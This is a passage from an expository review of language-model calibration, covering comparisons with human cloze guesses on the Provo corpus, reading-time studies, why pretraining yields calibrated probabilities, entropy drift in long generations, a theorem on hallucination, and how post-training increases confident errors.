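The Provo corpus contains 55 short passages from news, fiction and science writing. At each of 2,687 points in them, about 40 people guessed the next word from the text so far. Researchers can therefore compare a model's predictions with both the word the writer used and the words readers expected.

Ilia and Aziz calculated the ECE of each model's top word against the printed word, and the total variation distance between the model's whole distribution and the human answers. As a benchmark, they split the human answers to each context into two halves and measured the distance between the halves.

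| Source of guesses | ECE against the printed word | Mean distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human answers | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times for one word | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The models rank differently on the two measures. GPT-2 has the lowest ECE, lower even than that of the human answers, but its distributions are much farther from the human answers than two halves of those answers are from each other. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 made its ECE far worse but brought its distributions slightly closer to the human answers. Asking ChatGPT for a list improved its ECE but moved its distributions farther from the human answers.

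Much of the 0.42 distance between the two human halves may be due to chance, because each half has only about 20 answers per context. If only two words were possible and both were equally likely, two groups of 20 people would still differ by about 0.13 on average, and the difference grows when more words are plausible. To interpret the gap between 0.42 and 0.64, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60 percent before the distances resembled those between groups of people.

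GPT-2 did better where the context constrained the next word, for example after a verb that takes a particular preposition. It tended to be close to the human answers where the two halves of those answers differed by less than 0.15. In a regression with 15 possible predictors, disagreement between the halves was the strongest predictor of how far GPT-2 was from the human answers. This small base model therefore matched people fairly well on the prompts they found most predictable, and its poor average comes mainly from open-ended contexts.

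Ilia and Aziz also checked whether GPT-2 was choosing different words from people but of the same kind. Grouping words by part of speech or by meaning didn't change the overall pattern. Further training on other passages from the corpus didn't change it either, which suggests that an unfamiliar style of text wasn't the main cause.

### Measuring calibration when people disagree

Ilia and Aziz conclude from these results that researchers should not use ECE to judge language models' predictions. Their argument builds on *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which concerns classification. Suppose that 60 percent of people give each item one label and 40 percent give it another. A model that predicts these shares exactly has a confidence of 0.6. If a researcher counts the majority label as correct, the model is right every time and appears underconfident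 by 0.4. To reach an ECE of zero with the same answers, it would have to give the majority label a probability of 1, even though 40 percent of people chose the other label.

Baan and colleagues showed this with a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An imaginary "oracle" that reproduced the votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature lowered its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

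They propose a different standard, calibration to human uncertainty. For a next-word prediction, it requires that

P(a person gives word w | context) = the model's probability of w

for every word in every context. Errors on different prompts can't cancel, as they can in ECE, because the condition applies to each prompt separately. The cost is that researchers need many human answers to every prompt.

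The objection to majority labels applies to one of the tests on Provo. When Ilia and Aziz counted the most common human word as correct, the human answers had an ECE of 0.60. The most common word is always correct under this rule, so the ECE is 1 minus that word's average share of the answers. That share must have been about 40 percent, which also shows how hard it is for people to predict ordinary text.

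GPT-2's ECE of 0.02 is measured against the printed word, which is one writer's choice, rather than a majority vote. A model that gives its top word a probability of 0.6 passes this test if writers use that word 60 percent of the time, so it can pass even when the next word is uncertain. However, the test checks only the top word, and overconfidence in some contexts can offset underconfidence in others.

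The best reply to Ilia and Aziz is therefore that printed text and human guesses are different targets, because readers have to guess what the writer already plans to say. GPT-2's top-word probabilities can match how often those words appear in print even if its full distributions differ from readers' guesses.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people predicted web text less accurately than GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 1.3B did, and with higher perplexity, a measure that rises with log loss. A model that imitated human guessers perfectly would therefore probably be worse at next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining.

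The second finding comes from *Learning to vary*, in which Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained models to guess more like people. They trained GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on some of the Provo passages and tested them on others. The table gives the models' mean distance from the human answers. For comparison, the mean distance between two halves of the human answers was 0.443.

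| Training on Provo | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The printed word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |

Training on printed words hardly changed either model, but training on human answers brought both much closer to people. The number of examples can't fully explain the difference, since the second and third rows each use one word per context. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the most common of 40 answers carries more information than a single printed word.

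Groot and colleagues also tested both models on factual questions with one right answer. Mistral became less accurate after training on all the human answers to match their variety, while GPT-2, which had scored poorly to begin with, improved moderately.

ChatGPT was far from both targets when asked for one word at a time, so the choice of target doesn't explain its poor results. But the prompt asked for a guess, and always giving the best guess pushes confidence toward 1, as with the bent coin. Ilia and Aziz attribute the poor match to training on human preferences. BLOOM's results suggest that size alone isn't responsible, because BLOOM is over a thousand times larger than this version of GPT-2 and scored about the same. ChatGPT also differs from both models in its training text and in how the researchers prompted it, so this experiment can't isolate the cause.

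### Predictability and reading time

People read predictable words faster, so researchers can study human expectations from reading times without asking people to guess. They usually convert a word's probability into its surprisal, which is the log loss on that word.

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared surprisal from GPT-2 with surprisal from cloze answers on six sets of reading times. GPT-2 added predictive power beyond the cloze data on the four eye-tracking sets. The other two, in which readers pressed a key to reveal the next words, showed no significant difference.

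It might seem to follow that GPT-2 captures people's expectations better than people's own answers do. To find out why it had the advantage, Nair and Oh removed three of its features in turn:

- **Resolution.** They drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, about 40 to 90 per context, and calculated probabilities from those samples.
- **Distinctions between similar words.** They grouped the vocabulary into clusters and gave each word its cluster's total probability, so that "couch" and "sofa" could count as the same prediction.
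- **Rare words.** They removed the probabilities of infrequent tokens and rescaled the rest.

Each change made GPT-2 a worse predictor of reading times. Its advantage over cloze data disappeared when it was limited to as few samples as the cloze task has answers. Much of the weakness of cloze data therefore seems to come from having too few answers. Nair and Oh expect larger samples to help, but they note that the cloze task would still give people unlimited time to produce a word, while readers form expectations within a fraction of a second.

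Language models that predict text better do not always predict human reading times better. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* reports that the smallest GPT-2 fit reading times better than both simple word-sequence models and the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. Oh and Linzen attribute such reversals to models' superior memory. A name like "Tupelo" slows down readers who don't know it, but a large model gives it a high probability. A large model's confidence on a factual prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether people would find the answer predictable.

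### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old. The base models date from 2019 to 2023, and the most capable model of any kind is GPT-4o, from 2024. None of the studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

The GPT-4o results also depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues told the model to simulate 100 people of different backgrounds and set the temperature to 1.5. They used one prompt that asked for a possible completion and encouraged uncommon, creative and even mistaken answers, and a shorter one that asked for one plausible next word. The table shows how far GPT-4o's average entropy on English sentences was above or below that of people.

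| Method | Prompt encouraging variety | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 log-probabilities | −0.40 bits | −1.54 bits |
| 100 sampled answers | +1.06 bits | −0.61 bits |

The same model therefore appears more or less varied than people, depending on the prompt and the method. Using 20 log-probabilities also limits the model's measured entropy to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The entropy of people's answers reached 6.6 bits for the most open-ended of the German sentences.

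Even if GPT-4o had matched the entropy of people's guesses, it could have predicted different words, because two distributions can be equally spread out over entirely different answers. The researchers recommend measures that compare whole distributions instead.

Results from smaller models don't show how current models would compare with human guessers. In the Pythia family, larger models came closer to people's cloze answers, but in the reading studies, larger and more accurate models fit people's reading data less well.

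## Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes log loss, and a model gets the lowest expected log loss by giving every continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Calibration can therefore emerge without anyone training for it. A full argument also has to explain why real models tend to be calibrated even though none reaches the lowest possible loss.

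### Log loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose " Paris" follows a certain kind of prompt with frequency p, and a model gives it probability q. With all other tokens grouped as one alternative, the model's expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p.

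The same holds for the whole vocabulary. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the expected loss into two parts, which for a single context are

expected log loss = entropy of the true distribution + Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part depends only on the text, so a model can't change it. The second part, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. A model that matched the true distribution in every context would have the lowest possible loss and would be calibrated.

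However, developers can only minimize the loss on a finite training text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that the model with the lowest loss on that text would give each token a probability equal to the share of times it followed exactly the same context there. This counting model would be wildly overconfident on new text, because most long contexts occur only once. For example, the phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once in the training text of the Pythia models, so the counting model would give a probability of 1 to the token that followed it.

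Pythia 12B doesn't do this. Its distribution after that phrase has an entropy of 6.15, about that of an even split over 470 tokens. Izzo compared Pythia models with the counting model on roughly 84,000 contexts of different lengths and frequencies. The best matches were mostly frequent contexts with a fixed continuation, such as a fragment of markup that occurs 6.4 million times. For a fifth of the contexts, the total variation distance between the Pythia and counting-model distributions was at most 0.0056.

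The match was much worse for frequent contexts with many possible continuations. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the distance between Pythia 12B's probabilities and the training counts had a correlation of 0.81 with the entropy of the continuations in the training text. Models that failed to match the counts tended to spread their probability too widely rather than favor a wrong token. Pretraining therefore seems to fit predictable contexts best, at least among contexts that appear in the training text.

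### A correction that training should have found

There is reason to expect calibration even if a model doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7 on many prompts, but that token comes next only 60 percent of the time. Its average loss on these prompts is about 0.696. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673 without any new information. If this correction is easy to learn, the network should already have learned it during training.

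Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a version of this argument for whole texts. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. The correction multiplies the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then divides all probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1. If m is the total probability that the model originally gives to A, and r is the share of real texts that belong to A, the loss becomes

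L(s) = L(1) − r log s + log(1 + (s − 1)m)

The second term comes from the multiplication, which affects only texts in A. The third comes from dividing by the new total, which affects every text. At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this function is

m − r

Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration by the size of this slope, δ. If the model gives A a total probability of 0.7 but only 60 percent of real texts belong to A, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. The best value of s, about 0.64, brings the total down to 0.6. If no small change in s can lower the loss, m equals r.

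This is a weak form of calibration because it checks only one threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a set of data exactly when no correction based only on its confidence in the top answer would lower its loss on that data. Such a correction might, for example, lower the top answer's probability whenever it is 0.7 and raise it whenever it is 0.9. Similarly, a model is close to calibrated when these corrections could lower its loss only slightly.

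The researchers assume, but don't prove, that training finds whichever of these corrections are easy to learn. They cite partial support from an earlier theorem, which shows that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those corrections.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument applies to data like the pretraining text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, likewise predicts calibrated confidence when the training data are representative of the task. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives TruthfulQA as an example of a test that doesn't meet this condition, because its questions target common misconceptions.

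To correct its probabilities for only one kind of prompt, a network must be able to recognize that kind. Trivia questions and arithmetic problems should be easy to recognize because they look different from other text. It would be much harder to recognize questions whose usual answer has recently become outdated.

A correction also has to be easy to compute. For a single token, the network already produces the probability that needs correcting and only has to change one logit. An answer with many possible wordings is harder because the network has to adjust the first token's probability before it has produced any of the answer. Matching the complete distribution in every case would require more different corrections than a network could learn from a realistic amount of data, so the researchers expect confidence calibration but not their stricter "full calibration".

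Calibration also depends on how long developers train a model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests that some image classifiers are severely overconfident because their developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

Log loss penalizes small errors very weakly near certainty. If a model gives 0.9999 to tokens that come next 99.9 percent of the time, it understates its error rate by a factor of ten. Correcting this would reduce log loss by only 0.0014 per prediction, about a sixteenth of the reduction in the 70 percent example. In the earlier example with a true rate of 99 percent, the reduction is 0.036. Training therefore strongly discourages gross overconfidence but does much less to make a model distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999.

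### Looking for a leftover correction

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested directly whether training had left an easy correction unused. They took 45 base models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters and ran them on 96 texts from the web in August 2026, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. They then adjusted the top token's probability p using the formula

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

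where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The other tokens kept their relative probabilities. The researchers chose a and b on half of the texts, measured the loss on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

The correction barely reduced log loss. The largest reduction was 0.044 percent, for Pythia 12B. The reduction for Qwen2.5 72B was 0.001 percent, and the loss rose slightly for one model. More flexible corrections to the whole distribution reduced the loss by less than 0.34 percent, and the gains were generally largest in small models.

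For Pythia 12B, correcting the top token's probability would reduce the loss by about 0.001 per token. A model's loss would rise by about that much if all its predictions had a confidence of 0.5 and were off by 0.02. This small effect is consistent with the low ECEs in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Full-ECE also fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, which suggests that pretraining improves calibration.

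Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn that small gains from correction don't prove that the remaining miscalibration is small, because a better correction might find more. Their corrections used only the model's probabilities, so they couldn't treat trivia differently from recipes. The test is also insensitive near certainty. If a model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a tenth of its predictions, and the true rate for those was 0.999, the error would add an average of about 0.00014 to the loss per token, slightly less than the correction reduced it for the median model. The correction for the top token also left any probability stored as exactly 1 unchanged.

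### Multiple-choice questions

Earlier work had found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed lettered answers, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave those letters with how often they were correct. The tests included MMLU, TruthfulQA and the large BIG-bench collection.

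The largest models were well calibrated on most of these tests, even on difficult logic questions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included five worked examples. It was also good on TruthfulQA, which shows that a model can be calibrated even where the theory doesn't predict it. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training.

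Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Lettered options reduce each answer to a single token, so its probability isn't split among different phrasings. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix the problem. Choosing the best listed answer is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

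In another test, the researchers showed the models one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated at most levels of confidence but overconfident near 0 and 1. This overconfidence is the result most relevant to predictable prompts, because their probabilities mostly lie near 1.

Models had more difficulty judging answers they had generated themselves. Without worked examples, the probability they assigned to "true" was usually near 50 percent and poorly calibrated. Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 examples. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own wrong answers are harder to reject because the model already rated them as plausible.

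### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests calibration on open-ended questions by drawing 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group gives the right answer. If 35 of 50 replies say Paris in some form, the confidence is 0.7. In a model with what the paper calls semantic calibration, answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time.

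The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, write out its reasoning first. They ran more than 650 combinations of model, data set and answer style.

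Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with less than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters rather than the frequency of meanings.

Models lost this calibration on both sets of mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a modest share of the replies. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence is then only 0.6, although its most common answer is correct.

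The theory predicts this difference. To correct its confidence in an answer from the first token onward, a network must be able to estimate how likely it is to give that answer, though it doesn't need to identify the correct one. This estimate is often easy when the model replies directly, but when it has to work through a problem, the final answer may depend on steps it hasn't taken yet.

The researchers tested this explanation on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated. This is a correlation across a few related models on one data set, but it agrees with the theory's main prediction.

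The experiment provides little evidence about differences near certainty, because 50 replies are too few to measure them and the researchers smoothed their calibration measure over a width of 0.05.

### Why calibration drifts in long texts

Good next-token calibration doesn't guarantee that a long generated text will resemble human writing. When a model generates text, it predicts from its own output instead of real text, and that output may contain combinations of words that were absent from its training data.

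If a model gives unusual tokens a total probability of 0.009 at each step, as in the " Paris" example, it has about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one over 500 steps. Human texts may contain just as many unusual tokens, but a human writer usually has a reason for them and continues accordingly. After producing an unusual token, a model may have no good basis for predicting what follows. Its distribution then spreads out, which makes further unusual tokens more likely.

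In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how language models' entropy drifts upward as they generate long texts. GPT-2's log loss on human text was equivalent to an even choice among 23.7 words, while its entropy in its own long texts was equivalent to an even choice among 61.2. Three other models showed the same problem to different degrees.

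The researchers also proved that a small error per step offers little protection in the worst case. Let ε be the model's average KL divergence from the true distribution per word, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. After a tiny adjustment to rule out near-zero probabilities, the gap between the model's log loss on real text and its entropy per word on generated text is at most

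√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

For a text of 1,000 words and an ε of only 0.0005, the square root is about 1, so the limit is slightly above log M. No distribution over M words can have an entropy higher than log M, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Real models need not drift as far as the bound allows, but the 2019 measurements show that they do drift.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) examined whether larger models have the same problem in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They call a model entropy-calibrated if its average entropy on its own generated text equals its log loss on human text. Scheibner and colleagues also compared entropy with log loss, but computed both on human text, where this drift can't occur.

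Cao and colleagues gave models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, and had them generate up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, but their entropy on the text they generated kept rising.

Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on ordinary text, such as articles and stories. The calibration error was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.05 for ordinary text and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger would reduce the error by about 11 percent on ordinary text and 50 percent on code.

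The researchers explain this difference with a simplified model that goes off track whenever it generates an item that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such an item after m training examples is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

In ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because new rare items keep appearing as fast as old ones become familiar. In the code data, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, close to the measured −0.3. With only three data sets, this agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

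Braverman and colleagues found a correction with a single adjustable number that would remove this drift and lower the log loss. It raises the probability of each complete text to some power and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute in practice. Although the correction is simple to write down, it is hard for a network to apply one token at a time, so the local argument gives no reason to expect training to find it.

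Lowering the temperature also reduces the entropy, but it raises the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a method could reduce the entropy without raising the log loss if it could accurately predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token. Their version isn't practical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. The drift matters much less for a one-token answer to a predictable prompt, because entropy and log loss start close together and diverge as the text gets longer.

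### Why a calibrated model must sometimes state false facts

Calibration can also conflict with accuracy. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must generate false statements at a minimum rate:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The first term on the right is the share of factual statements in the training text that state a fact found nowhere else in that text. The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin.

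Birthdays show why facts seen only once matter. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in a training text give a birthday that appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often birthday statements in new text will give a birthday missing from the training text. To match the frequencies in new text, a model has to reserve about 20 percent of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, because the model can't tell which dates are right and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one.

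The theorem concerns the calibration of statements, not tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produced gibberish, so they made few believable false claims.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that each document contains at most one relevant fact, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. The first two assumptions make the model's task easier, since errors in real training text would probably lead to more false statements. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know".

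Despite the paper's title, a model can avoid making false statements. For example, a program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a false fact. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because its predictions of ordinary text would be badly calibrated.

The theorem also places no meaningful limit on accuracy for common facts. The capital of France appears in many documents, so it adds nothing to the share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies separately to each type of fact, and the bound for the capitals of well-known countries would be close to zero. They argue that even references to academic papers usually appear in several places, so models probably invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

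The theorem does not cover arithmetic either, because its proof applies only to facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. A model that has never seen "347 + 586 =" can still learn the rules that determine the answer. Most of the predictable prompts discussed earlier depend on common facts, set phrases, rules or copying, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on them.

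Models can still make mistakes on such prompts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, correctly counted one.

The false statements that the theorem predicts also needn't be confident. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it produces will probably be wrong but will have a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. We would expect such variation from a widely spread distribution, although three answers from a post-trained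 model can only illustrate the point.

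## How post-training changes high probabilities

In 2023, OpenAI published reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training. They plot the probability that the model gave each answer letter on part of MMLU against how often that letter was correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, so a model can become more truthful while becoming less calibrated.

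Later studies of open models mostly found the same effect. The 2026 overview *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* concludes that instruction tuning and training on human ratings hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

### Why rewards and preferences favor one answer

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn the highest average reward. For a single prompt, the objective in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) amounts to maximizing

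expected reward = Σ p(reply) × reward(reply)

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 percent of them and answer B for the other 40 percent. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so the model earns the most by always giving A. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and predicts overconfidence for that reason. The reward also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

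The usual penalty for moving away from the original model stops the probability from reaching 1, but it doesn't restore the frequency. With a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence, the best new probabilities satisfy

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β)

If the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for A and β is 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The probability of A becomes 0.92, or 0.99 if β is 0.05, even though A is right 60 percent of the time in both cases.

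Preference training has a similar effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of replies of which raters preferred one. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

The loss is 0.127 when βΔ is 2, 0.018 when it is 4, and 0.002 when it is 6. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Paradox* that widening the gap lowers this loss, however wide the gap already is.

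Their proof assumes that raters agree on which reply is better. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B, the average loss does have a minimum. At a β of 0.1, the default in their experiments, reaching that minimum multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Two replies that began equally likely would end up with 98 and 2 percent of their combined probability.

Instruction tuning minimizes log loss, as pretraining does, but it can still damage calibration because a model that fits its examples of good responses may be miscalibrated on other questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests that tuning also makes the model's internal representations of different prompts less varied.

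Label smoothing reduced the calibration error of every model tuned in that study, with little loss of accuracy. The technique lowers the target probability for the token in the training example from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. On predictable prompts it could worsen calibration, because a model that matched a target of 0.9 would be underconfident about a token that always comes next.

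### Base and post-trained models on the same questions

Huang and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. They took 12,509 from PopQA, a set of questions generated from entries in the Wikidata database, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts. Each model answered by greedy decoding, and a program compared the answer with a list of accepted names.

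The study measures confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a three-token answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.86. In the table, confident answers are those with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the shares are calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
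|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain this, because two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493.

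These factors exaggerate the change in calibration, though, because the post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the number of confident answers rose from 1,444 to 5,592, and the share that were wrong rose from 2.6 to 10.7 percent. Both rose about fourfold, which together produced the 16-fold rise in errors. The fourfold rise in the error rate is the better measure of how much less reliable a confident answer became.

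Some of the study's figures conflict. In the main comparison, post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but in a breakdown by question set it raises accuracy for every model listed. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model makes 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in a test of training stages. Confident errors rise at least tenfold for every model in both the main comparison and the breakdown, so post-training does seem to increase them, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

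### From instruction tuning to reinforcement learning

To find out which stage of post-training was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a post-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. Its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length don't explain the differences.

| Stage completed | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | Entropy of first token |
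|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage of post-training made the problem worse. The largest relative increase came from instruction tuning, which uses neither rewards nor preferences, so rewards and preferences can explain only part of the total.

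Other studies of training stages found similar results. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that each stage of post-training worsened OLMo 2's calibration on TriviaQA. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that reinforcement learning broke base models' calibration over meanings. On chance prompts, Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2 moved further from the requested distribution at every stage.

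In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, the results depended heavily on the confidence measure. Instruction tuning appeared to reduce confident errors from 186 to 13, and DPO then raised them to 655. The apparent reduction arose because the instruction-tuned model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, where ordinary uncertainty about wording lowered the geometric mean. At a threshold of 0.80, the instruction-tuned model made 1,473 errors and the base model made 1,341.

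### The effect of the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. To separate the effect of the template from the effect of the changed weights, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a prompt with only "Q:", the question and "A:".

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt | Bare prompt relative to base |
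|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0 times without the template, which leaves out Mistral-7B. The base counts for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B also differ from those in the main comparison.

Huang and colleagues' counts don't fully support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. Without the template, LLaMA-3-8B kept only 90 of its 619 additional errors (15 percent), while Qwen3-8B kept 34 percent and Mistral-7B 51 percent. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none.

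The weights mattered more in a test on MMLU. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using the probabilities of all four answer letters. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it, so about five-sixths of the increase remained without the template. The template may matter less here because every prompt lists the possible answers, whereas in an open question it can also change how the model phrases its reply.

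### Confidence in the model's own answers

A chat template also marks who wrote each piece of text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether models report higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. For each of the four options in an MMLU question, they placed the option in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

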